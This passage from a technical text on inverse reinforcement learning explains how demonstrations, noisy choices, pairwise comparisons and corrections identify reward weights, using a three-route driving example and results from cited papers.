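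1. Find the optimal policy for the true weights, and compute μ(s,a) for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequality for each optimal action and each alternative.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test one, drop it and use a linear program to find the lowest value its left-hand side can take while the others hold. If that value is still not negative, the inequality was redundant.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from each possible starting state, and list the half-spaces that each one reveals.
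5. Pick the candidate that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

In the example with three routes, a single trip along B covers both half-spaces and the algorithm stops. If we add the second starting point and the teacher's policy takes only A from there, the trip along A requires w₁ ≥ w₂, which makes 3w₁ ≥ 2w₂ redundant. Two half-spaces remain, 2w₂ ≥ w₁ and w₁ ≥ w₂. Each trip covers one of them, so the algorithm selects both.

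Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with volume minimisation on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state-action pair. For each set of demonstrations, they fitted a reward by maximum likelihood and measured the loss of the resulting policy.

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
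| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

Volume minimisation stops too early at every sample size, and a thousandfold increase in samples only doubles the number of demonstrations it selects. Unless it removes redundant inequalities, the teacher has to demonstrate most of the grid's 81 states. Random pairs from the optimal policy (last row), about as many as SCOT selects, also achieve a far lower loss than volume minimisation. SCOT improves on this simpler baseline mainly in the share of wrong actions, which falls from 10.1% to 0.7%. Many of the wrong actions under random teaching evidently add little to the loss.

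Ties don't explain all of the early stopping. On 6×6 grids, Brown and Niekum had both algorithms teach a deterministic policy, so the demonstrations never showed two actions in the same state. Volume minimisation still selected too few demonstrations once there were ten or more features, even with a million samples.

Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set. For greedy covering, that factor normally bounds how much a fixed number of demonstrations covers. If some n demonstrations cover all the half-spaces, the first n greedy choices cover at least 63% of them. Covering all of them greedily can take more than n demonstrations, and the total can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of half-spaces. The guarantee also assumes error-free demonstrations and a learner that treats each one as a set of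 half-spaces. The 2026 successor by Larian and colleagues extends the greedy method to other kinds of feedback and to several environments.

A learner who knows that a teacher picked the examples can infer more about the weights than that they lie in the cone. Brown and Niekum give such a learner a likelihood that is also higher for weights under which the demonstrations would teach well. In a short chain of states coloured orange, white and black, one demonstration is consistent with several policies, and an ordinary Bayesian learner rates them equally. The modified learner favours the policy in which orange and black are equally preferable to white, because if black had been better than both other colours, a good teacher would have started at the far left and gone all the way to the right. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, the modified learner also needed fewer informative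 demonstrations than the ordinary one. The extra inference depends on the teacher having chosen well, whereas the cone requires only that the demonstrated actions be optimal.

### Teaching people what a robot will do

The same geometry applies when a robot is the expert and a person is the learner. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, taught people the reward of a delivery robot that receives a penalty for each action and a larger one for crossing mud. When the robot takes two extra actions to avoid a patch of mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for an action. A later demonstration, in which the robot drives through mud instead of making a longer detour, gives an upper limit on this ratio. Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which rules out the zero vector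 and removes the ambiguity of scale.

People forget and misunderstand, so an exact intersection of half-spaces is a poor model of what they believe. Someone may watch the demonstration about mud and then answer a test question as if mud were harmless. The half-space implied by that answer contradicts the earlier one, and their intersection might contain no weights. Lee and colleagues instead keep a collection of candidate weight vectors and adjust how plausible each one is. Candidates inside a new half-space all gain plausibility equally, while those outside it become exponentially less plausible the further they are from the boundary. The robot uses this estimate to choose its next demonstration and to correct mistakes. In a user study, the regret of people's test answers was 43% lower than with a baseline method.

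Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used the same curriculum to test whether people learn more when they explain their answers or correct a robot's mistakes. Of 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The results supported none of the six hypotheses about these interventions, although the two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between tests and the control group got worse. The explanations also provide some evidence about whether people reason about rewards as the cone assumes. Of the 25 participants who wrote them, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs between features, and these 15 predicted the robot's behaviour better than most of the others. The other ten fell into four groups of one to four people, which is too few to show that this style of reasoning caused the better results.

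## What noisy demonstrations reveal

A driver who sometimes takes A or C reveals more about the weights than one who never errs, as long as the chance of taking a route falls in a known way as the route gets worse. The observer can then work out how much worse A and C are from how often the driver takes them. This turns each inequality from the perfect driver into an equation, and the wedge of consistent weights shrinks to a point.

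### The soft-optimal policy

The exponential rule covers a single choice between routes. When a trip involves several choices, the value of an exit also depends on what the driver will do later, including any later lapses. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the standard definition of a soft-optimal policy, which consists of three linked equations:

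Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing soft-optimally from then on. V(s), the soft value of the state, is a smoothed maximum of the Q values, exceeding the largest by at most λ times the log of the number of actions. V approaches the ordinary maximum and the driver stops making mistakes as the temperature λ falls towards zero, while all exits become equally likely as λ grows.

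This policy maximises the expected discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, equal to λ times the entropy of each choice. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the driver wants to be unpredictable. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, each option carries a random shock, a bonus or penalty redrawn every time, which the driver sees and the observer doesn't. The driver always takes the best option, but the choices look random to the observer. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (also called a type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities are exactly the ones above.

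*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same distribution over trajectories for the same reward, so no record of trips can distinguish them. They differ in what counts as a mistake. A driver who takes route C because a friend lives along it has made no mistake in the economists' model.

### Two equations for two weights

With weights (1,1) and λ = 1, the driver takes A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The log of the ratio of two probabilities is again the difference between the two returns:

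B against A: −w₁ + 2w₂ = ln(0.576/0.212) = 1

B against C: 3w₁ − 2w₂ = ln(0.576/0.212) = 1

Adding the equations gives 2w₁ = 2, so the only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. The left-hand sides are the expressions that defined the wedge for route B, but a perfect driver reveals only that neither is negative. Under the vector (3,2), which is also in that wedge, the second log-ratio would be 5 instead of 1, and the driver would take C about 150 times less often than B. A few weeks of noisy trips would be enough to distinguish (3,2) from (1,1).

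If λ is unknown, both right-hand sides become λ and the solution becomes (λ,λ), so the scale is ambiguous again. The same happens with sequences of choices, because multiplying R and λ by the same positive number also multiplies Q and V by that number and leaves the policy unchanged.

Setting λ = 1 by convention expresses the weights in units of the driver's noise. The length of the weight vector then depends on both how strong the driver's preferences are and how consistently the driver chooses, so a driver with weights (2,2) may care twice as much as one with (1,1) or may choose more consistently. A task reward of known size distinguishes these cases here as well. A bonus of 1.5 for taking A raises the log-ratio of A to B by 1.5/λ, so the size of the increase gives λ.

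### What behaviour determines about an unrestricted reward

Now suppose that the reward can be any function of the state and action, and that the observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ exactly. Rearranging the three equations gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows everything on the right except the function V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. Substituting any function v for V gives a reward R with soft value v and soft-optimal policy π.

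The proof is short. Let V be the soft value that the computed reward really has, and let g = (V − v)/λ. Substituting the reward into the equation for V gives

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)])

At the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument at the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

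If two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, with soft values V₁ and V₂, the log terms cancel when we subtract one reward from the other, leaving potential shaping with h = V₂ − V₁. Behaviour therefore determines a general reward only up to potential shaping. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A city with a million junctions and four exits from each has four million rewards. The four probabilities at each junction sum to one, so the policy has only three million independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per junction. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to Q combining the immediate reward with the value of what comes next, so a driver who favours an exit may like the road itself or the place it leads to.

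Economists knew most of this earlier. Rust showed in 1994 that behaviour alone does not identify the rewards in these models. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that essentially only a function of the state is left undetermined. Kang also credits Cao and colleagues with the explicit version for entropy-regularised decision processes.

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming the reward of one action in each state is known, which supplies exactly the missing number of equations. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, this action was replacement, and its reward came from the price of a new engine. Kang calls this a normalisation because it rules out no behaviour. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly, but the other rewards are wrong, and predictions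 about a changed environment may be wrong too. The choice of value is therefore harmless only if nobody uses the reward outside its original environment.

### What linearity adds

A linear reward has far fewer unknowns. No combination of the two road features is a shaping term, so noisy demonstrations identify both weights once λ is known.

The log-ratios also give linear equations for the weights when a trip involves many choices. Rawat and Rust describe a method from 1993, due to Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, that uses this fact. Let μ(s,a) again be the expected discounted features from action a onwards, and let e(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of −log π over the later choices. Then Q(s,a) = w·μ(s,a) + λe(s,a), and for any two actions a and b,

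w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) − λ(e(s,a) − e(s,b))

The observer can use the policy and the transition probabilities to compute everything here except w. In the city with a million junctions, the three million inequalities become three million equations in two weights.

### The min-max loss and its curvature

With a limited number of trips, the observed frequencies are only estimates, and the equations will generally contradict one another slightly. A learner therefore looks for the weights that fit best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses a common way of doing this, for trips with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The learner minimises

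L(w) = max over π of [w·μ(π) + λ·entropy(π)] − w·μ̂_E

where μ̂_E is the average feature total of the n demonstrations. For any given w, the maximum finds the soft-optimal policy and its score. The learner then chooses the weights under which the expert falls short of that score by the least. Hence the name "min-max".

In the example with three routes, the maximum equals λ log Σ exp(return/λ), summed over the routes. The gradient of the loss is μ(π_w) − μ̂_E, the feature expectation of the soft-optimal policy for w minus the average in the demonstrations. At the minimum the two are equal, so the method is a form of feature matching. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's version, it can also determine the weights, because the loss is convex and usually has a single minimum. With unlimited data, the loss equals λ times the negative log-likelihood, so min-max and maximum likelihood give the same answer. They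 also agree on any finite set of demonstrations if the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Under deterministic dynamics, it is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the soft-optimal policy, divided by λ. For the driver with weights (1,1) and λ = 1, it is

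| | Fast road | Scenic road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 1.94 | −1.70 |
| Scenic road | −1.70 | 1.70 |

The paper proves that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of H, the set of vectors v for which Hv = 0. Under deterministic dynamics, v·Hv is the variance of v·φ across the driver's trips, divided by λ. A soft-optimal driver takes every route some of the time, so the variance is zero only if v·φ is the same for every route. Adding such a v to the weights changes every return by the same amount, so the driver still takes each route equally often as before. In general, v·Hv is 1/λ times a sum of expected squared advantages, which is zero only if v·φ acts as a shaping term on everything the driver might do.

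The kernel, the set of vectors v under which all routes tie, does not depend on the weights w, so the sets of equivalent weight vectors are parallel copies of one subspace. For a perfect driver, by contrast, these sets are wedges whose widths differ from route to route. With total length as a third feature, the kernel equals the null space of the feature matrix, which consists of the multiples of (1,1,−1).

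### How quickly the estimate improves

With two features, the kernel contains only zero, but the loss is much flatter in one direction than in the other. The eigenvalues of H, about 3.52 and 0.118, are the loss's curvatures along two perpendicular directions. The first direction is close to (1,−1), the trade-off between the two kinds of road. The second is close to (1,1), the overall scale of the weights. At λ = 1, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 1/√(n × eigenvalue) in each direction, or about 0.05 for the first and 0.29 for the second after 100 trips.

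So the observer knows the direction of the weight vector to within about 2° and its scale to within about 20%. By contrast, perfect trips along B would leave a 30° wedge of possible directions, however many trips the observer saw. The scale is harder to learn because B is only one unit better than A and C under (1,1), so changing the scale has little effect on the frequencies. Reducing the standard error of the scale to 0.05 would take about 3,000 trips.

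Learning is slower if the driver is much steadier or much more erratic. At λ = 0.1, the driver leaves route B about once in 11,000 trips, so a record of 100 trips will almost certainly look like a perfect driver's. At λ = 10, the driver takes the three routes on 32%, 36% and 32% of trips, and the standard errors after 100 trips rise to 0.44 and 3.0.

The paper measures error in the Hessian norm, √(v·Hv) for an error v, which weights each direction by its effect on behaviour. An error of 0.29 along the flat direction raises B's share of trips from 58% to 62%. An error of 0.05 along the steep direction moves about 3% of trips from C to A. The two errors are equally large in this norm, although the first is more than five times as long.

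The main theorem bounds the squared error in this norm, with high probability, by a constant times d*/n plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². The effective dimension d* equals λ times the number of features if the expert is soft-optimal and the dynamics are deterministic. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution over trajectories is from the expert's, also falls to its lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/n. Earlier bounds on how far the loss lies above its minimum shrank only like 1/√n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations improved them by a factor of ten, compared with a hundred for the new bound. The new bound holds even if no weights fit the expert exactly, in which case the estimate approaches the weights that fit best.

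Like Abbeel and Ng's formula, the theorem is a poor guide to how many demonstrations a small task needs. With the constants in its proof, a guarantee with 95% confidence for the three routes would require at least about 40,000 trips. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales.

A lower bound shows that no other estimator can improve on this rate, even if the learner knows in advance that the true weights lie in some tiny region. For any estimator and any large enough n, that region contains weights for which the squared error is at least cλk/n with probability at least 1/2, where k is the number of features and c is a fixed constant. The bound assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, a linear reward and a kernel that contains only zero. Under deterministic dynamics, it matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

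### When chance affects the trip

The two bounds can differ when the dynamics are random. Suppose that roadworks divert half of all trips over an extra 2 km of fast road, whichever route the driver chose. The diversions carry no information about the driver's preferences, but they change the average features that the learner matches under the min-max loss. If 55 trips out of 100 include a diversion, the average distance on fast roads is 0.1 km higher than expected, and the learner fits this excess as if it reflected the driver's preferences. Even if the route frequencies are exactly as predicted, the estimate moves from (1,1) to about (1.43,1.43). The effective dimension rises from 2 to about 6.1, which triples the expected squared error.

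Maximum likelihood avoids the problem because it considers only what the driver chose in each situation. Its effective dimension stays at the number of features, so according to the paper it should close the gap when the model is correct. It is easy to apply here because the diversion comes after the driver's only choice. When random events occur between choices, however, the likelihood may no longer be convex in the weights. The paper gives a two-step example in which the weights halfway between two candidates fit worse than either, so an algorithm that gradually improves the fit is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Nobody yet knows whether any method can be both as accurate as possible and efficient to compute under random dynamics, even in problems with few states.

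### How much depends on the assumed noise

The single answer (1,1) depends heavily on the exponential rule. A driver who picks a route at random on 64% of mornings and takes the best route on the others would also take A, B and C on about 21%, 58% and 21% of trips. But how often this driver makes a mistake doesn't depend on how bad the mistake is, so every vector inside the wedge for B fits equally well. The same data then narrow down the reward no further than a perfect driver's choices would. Rawat and Rust call the extreme-value assumption behind the exponential rule restrictive, but it yields simple formulas, whereas other natural choices, such as normally distributed shocks, require much more computation.

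The assumption is partly testable when there are more equations than weights. Three routes give only two equations, which two weights can satisfy whatever the frequencies are. Suppose we add the fourth route, with 1 km of fast road and 2 km of scenic road. Under weights (1,1), the exponential rule predicts that the driver will take it on about 7% of trips, and A and C on about 20% each. The driver who picks at random takes all three inferior routes equally often. No weights can reproduce that under the exponential rule, because these three routes tie only if both weights are zero, and then B would tie with them as well.

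Cao and colleagues give a similar test for sequences of choices when the reward depends only on the state. For some fixed action a₀, there must be a function v that satisfies

λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ(E[v(s′)|s,a] − E[v(s′)|s,a₀])

for every state and action. This is one equation for each state-action pair and only one unknown for each state, so many policies fail. A failure means that the noise rule or the restriction on the reward is wrong, without indicating which. If the reward is unrestricted, there is nothing to test, because some reward then explains any policy that gives every action a positive probability. For linear rewards, the test is therefore also a test of the feature list. A driver who cares about something missing from the list can fail it even if the exponential rule describes their choices perfectly.

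## What comparisons and corrections reveal

Choosing between two trips takes less skill than driving one well, and the person collecting the answers can choose which trips to compare. But each answer concerns only two trips, so a set of comparisons gives information about the reward weights only in the directions in which the paired trips' features differ.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, the probability that a person prefers a trip with feature totals Φ₁ to one with feature totals Φ₂ is

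P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂)/λ))

With weights (1,1) and λ = 1, a driver prefers B to A 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C half the time. The log-odds of an answer, meaning the log of the ratio of its probability to that of the opposite answer, equal w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂)/λ, which is linear in the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that fitting the weights is therefore logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. The inputs are the feature differences and the coefficients are w/λ.

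Unlimited answers about one pair reveal only w·δ/λ, where δ = Φ₁ − Φ₂. As with the ordering of policies, any part of w perpendicular to all the compared differences has no effect, so comparisons identify only the part of w/λ in the span of those differences. This span can be smaller than the span of all the differences the environment allows, because the comparisons may not include every pair.

Suppose a researcher asks only about A and C. Their difference is (4, −4), so the log-odds of choosing A are 4(w₁ − w₂)/λ, and the answers give information only about w₁ − w₂. With λ = 1, drivers with weights (1.2, 1), (5.2, 5) and (−0.8, −1) all pick A 69% of the time, although B is the best route for the first two and the worst for the third. Asking about B and A as well separates them, because their log-odds of choosing B are 0.8, 4.8 and −1.2. These two differences span the plane, so the researcher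 can use the third pair, B and C, as a check. The log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of B over A plus those of A over C. If they don't, no reward function, linear or not, can explain the answers under this model.

A researcher might also give each route its own score to cover anything the features miss. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a rank condition for this case. With one route's score set to zero, the comparisons must supply as many independent equations as there are remaining scores and weights. Three routes with fixed features fail this condition because they supply only two equations for two scores and two weights, so any change in the weights can be offset by changing the scores. The weights become identifiable only if the routes' features vary enough between comparisons, for example because roadworks lengthen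 different routes on different days.

### Scale and temperature

Doubling both w and λ leaves every probability unchanged, just as it does for noisy demonstrations. The problem also arises without the exponential rule. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) does not specify the noise distribution, and multiplying the scores, weights and noise by the same positive number still changes no outcome. One remedy in that paper is to fix one weight at 1. If the weight on fast road is 1, the weight on scenic road is the number of fast kilometres that one scenic kilometre is worth. This assumes that the driver likes fast roads, because no positive multiple of a negative weight equals 1.

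When several people answer, treating their temperatures as equal can distort the direction of the weights as well as their scale. Suppose two people share the weights (3,2), but one has λ = 0.5 and the other λ = 2. B's true return exceeds A's by 1 and C's by 5. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both people gives log-odds of about 1.11 and 3.23, and fitted weights of (2.17,1.64). A scenic kilometre then seems to be worth 0.76 fast ones instead of 0.67, and more answers will not correct this. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that give each annotator a separate temperature. These models can recover the shared direction and the ratio between the temperatures, but not the overall scale.

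### The norm in which the error shrinks

How quickly an estimate improves in each direction depends on how much the compared trips differ in that direction. The data covariance matrix records this:

Σ = average of δδᵀ over the compared pairs

For an error v in the weights, the matching norm is √(v·Σv), the root mean square of the mistakes that v causes in the predicted reward differences between the compared trips. If the questions are split equally among the three pairs of routes, an error of (1,1) has a norm of 0.82 and an error of (1,−1) has a norm of 5.7, although both have the same Euclidean length. If all the questions compare A and C, every multiple of (1,1) has a norm of zero. Statisticians call this a semi-norm because a nonzero error can have a norm of zero.

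With k features and n comparisons, the best achievable squared error in this norm is proportional to k/n. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, credit this rate to several earlier papers, including one by Shah and colleagues from 2016 and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They show that if people care about only a few features, so that only s of the k weights are nonzero, the rate improves to s·log(k/s)/n. For 4,096 features, of which 50 matter, this is about 19 times smaller, ignoring constants. The estimator that achieves this rate has to search every possible set of 50 features, which is infeasible, but a standard penalty on the sum of the absolute weights comes close under extra assumptions about Σ. Yao and colleagues also show that their lower bound depends on the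 rank of Σ, which is the number of independent directions that the comparisons test, rather than on the total number of features.

All these rates describe how well the learner predicts reward differences between trips like the ones compared. They do not limit the error in directions the questions never tested.

How much a comparison reveals also depends on how predictable the answer is. If p is the probability of one answer, a comparison adds p(1 − p)δδᵀ/λ² to the Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. Larger differences between trips increase the size of δ, but they also make the answer more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). For the driver with weights (1,1) and λ = 1, comparing two trips along B with two along A gives about twice as much information about the scale of the weights as comparing one with one. Comparing ten with ten gives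 only about a fortieth as much as comparing one with one, because the driver almost always picks B. A comparison gives the most information about the scale when the better option has about a 92% chance of being chosen.

### Answers to the same prompt

Reward models for language models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Any part of the features that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference between the two answers, so adding any amount c(prompt) to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. This doesn't affect which of several answers to one prompt scores highest, but it can change which answers are kept when a developer scores answers to thousands of prompts and uses the top 30% as training data.

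In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this drawback by training versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on human ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between answers, while another learned only the differences. The second version ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version picked the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the second version's picks had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

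Comparisons do not determine the offset, but its value in a trained model is not arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This removed most of the offset and preserved every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and fell most for a model trained on pairwise preferences. The offset evidently contained useful information. The comparisons could not have supplied it, so it presumably came from the way the pretrained network generalises.

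Comparing answers to different prompts would add the missing directions to the span. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. The annotator in these experiments was a reward model, which could score any answer on one common scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that comparing across prompts requires assuming that people have such a scale too. They may not have one for answers as different as a poem and a tax calculation.

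### Comparisons without noise

If a person never errs, each answer restricts the weights to a half-space, as a perfect demonstration does. Preferring A to C means w·(4,−4) ≥ 0. Repeating the question gives no new information, so the strength of the preference remains unknown.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) turn reported preferences into constraints in a linear program. Each strict preference must hold by at least a small margin, which excludes the zero weight vector. Each report of indifference becomes an equation, as a tie between demonstrated actions does.

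Other signals can partly replace the missing information about preference strength. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are generally faster than others. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), therefore ranks response times only within groups, such as the answers of a single annotator. In synthetic tests, it needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset.

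### Choosing questions with cutting planes

Someone who can choose the questions can make each answer remove a large part of the remaining region. This is how Shi and Knox fit the weights in their procedure for non-experts. They start with a box of possible weights and repeat four steps:

1. Compute a centre of the remaining region. One choice is the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of the distances to the region's boundaries.
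2. Choose a plane through the origin and the centre.
3. Invent two trajectories whose feature difference is perpendicular to that plane, and ask which one is better.
4. Keep the side of the plane that agrees with the answer.

With two features, this amounts to repeatedly halving a range of angles. Suppose the true weights are (1.2, 1), at an angle of 39.8°, and the learner knows only that both weights are positive. The learner first asks whether the driver would rather have one more kilometre of fast road or one more of scenery. The driver chooses fast road, which leaves 0° to 45°. The learner then offers 1 km of fast road or 2.41 km of scenery. The driver chooses scenery, which leaves 22.5° to 45°. After seven answers, the range is 0.7° wide.

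The number of questions is of order n log κ, where n is the number of features and κ is n times the size of the initial box divided by the tolerance. The factor n appears because shrinking a region tenfold in every direction divides its volume by 10ⁿ, while each answer removes a roughly constant share of the volume. For ten features and a box 100 times the tolerance, n log₂ κ is about 100. The bound is based on volume, so it has the drawback already noted for cones. With more than two features, many planes pass through the origin and the centre, so it would be sensible to choose one that cuts across the region's longest direction.

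Because the trajectories are invented, the questions can test any direction in weight space, even one along which no available routes differ. The designer can also round the numbers to make them easier to read. However, people may judge impossible trips less reliably than familiar ones, and Shi and Knox present the method without experiments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) also ask about imagined trajectories, but only in pairs that differ in at most two features. In a test where a known reward function generated the answers instead of people, these pairs needed no more answers than real trajectories did.

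The larger weakness is that every answer must be correct. The method asks only questions that the earlier answers leave open, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistake goes unnoticed. If the driver with weights (1.2,1) gets the first question wrong, the remaining range is 45° to 90°, and the estimate will settle at 45° even if every later answer is correct. That is only 5° off, but a driver with weights (3,1) who made the same mistake would also end up at 45°, and a car using the 45° weights would take B instead of A.

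The method is also designed to use questions whose options are close in value, which are the ones people are most likely to get wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model with λ = 1, the driver with weights (1.2, 1) answers the first question correctly only 55% of the time. Asking about ten kilometres instead of one raises this to 88%, so the size of the invented differences affects accuracy as well as readability.

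### Which kind of feedback narrows the weights most

Larian and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback in a small grid world with two features, assuming that people never err. For budgets of 1 to 20 randomly chosen queries, they measured how much of the unit disc of weights remained possible. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. Comparisons left a much larger region at first but nearly matched demonstrations by 15 to 20 queries, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much larger regions. With unlimited data, though, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

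With the three routes, for example, a single demonstration of B implies that B is at least as good as both A and C, whereas a comparison gives only one of these inequalities. But more demonstrations from the same starting point can't show whether A is better than C, because the driver never takes either. The table gives the directions that remain possible for a driver with weights (1.2,1), assuming that a parked car earns no reward.

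| Feedback | Directions left | Share of all directions |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, B over A | 26.6° to 206.6° | 50% |
| No emergency stop during trips on A, B and C | 0° to 90° | 25% |
| One demonstration of B | 26.6° to 56.3° | 8% |
| All three comparisons | 26.6° to 45° | 5% |

Larian and colleagues prove that an emergency stop, or the decision not to make one, constrains only the weights of features that occur on that trip. A passenger who rides route A without stopping the car therefore reveals nothing about the weight they give to scenery.

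If the driver steers the car from A onto B, the correction gives the same inequality as a comparison between the two. Both trips in a correction must start from the same place, so corrections cannot reveal preferences between trips with different starting points. In the example, all three routes start from the same place, so unlimited corrections reveal as much as unlimited comparisons.

According to the paper's propositions, unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller region than demonstrations. This is false for w* = (1,1). Routes A and C tie at 4, so comparing them adds no constraint, because the paper's definition counts only strict preferences. The demonstration of B already implied the other two comparisons, B over A and B over C, so both regions run from 26.6° to 56.3°. The claim holds for w* = (1.2,1), where A earns 4.8 and C earns 4. The preference for A over C adds the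 constraint w₁ ≥ w₂, which removes 38% of the region.

An assumption in the paper's appendix closes the gap by requiring at least one comparison that the demonstrations do not already imply. Ties can violate this assumption, and so can having only two routes, because every comparison would then repeat the demonstration. The definition also excludes the most useful answer available under (1,1), which is that the driver is indifferent between A and C. That answer would give w₁ = w₂ and, together with the preference for B, would fix the direction at 45°.

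The ranking is based on the number of queries, but driving a whole route takes longer than answering one question, so accounting for effort might favour comparisons sooner. The ranking also depends on which queries people get. In a second grid world, with lava to avoid, emergency stops gave more information than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops happened just before the lava and most random pairs of trajectories hardly differed in contact with it.

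### Judging segments by summed reward or by regret

So far, a person has compared whole trips by their total reward. In practice researchers often show short segments of behaviour, and it is less clear what people judge. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in the segment fall short of the best ones available. If nothing in the environment is random,

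regret of a segment = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the highest return still achievable from a state. The Bradley-Terry rule then applies to regret, and the segment with less of it is more likely to win.

Suppose a driver with weights (1,1) compares the first 3 km of route A with the first 3 km of route B, where the fast road comes first. Both segments consist of 3 km of fast road, so their feature difference is zero and their summed rewards are equal. Under the summed-reward model, the driver is equally likely to prefer either segment, whatever the weights. But after those 3 km, the driver can earn at most 1 more unit of reward on A and 2 more on B. The regrets are therefore 1 and 0, and under the regret model the driver prefers the segment from B 73% of the time. The driver's answer gives information about the weights only under the regret model, where its probability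 depends on w·(−1,2).

Segments of equal length cause a more general problem for the summed-reward model. Every kilometre in the example is either fast or scenic, so the difference between two segments of equal length is always a multiple of (1,−1). Such comparisons depend only on w₁ − w₂, like the comparison between A and C. They can't distinguish (1,1) from (−1,−1), under which the car avoids B. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that preferences between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at each step, although such a constant matters when trips can end after different numbers of steps. In their experiments, the summed-reward model performed very poorly in such tasks unless they added a workaround.

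They show that even unlimited summed-reward preferences also fail to determine the optimal policies when the answers are noiseless, for the reason the lift bridge illustrated, and when each segment is a single step, because such segments give no information about the discount factor. They prove that regret-based preferences always determine the optimal policies, with or without noise, though not necessarily the weights.

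People have a harder task under the regret model because they must recognise good decisions. The model also makes odd predictions about luck. If a gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, taking it is better on average than a safe 0. The model therefore predicts that people will usually prefer seeing someone take the gamble and lose over seeing someone play safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how the researcher asks.

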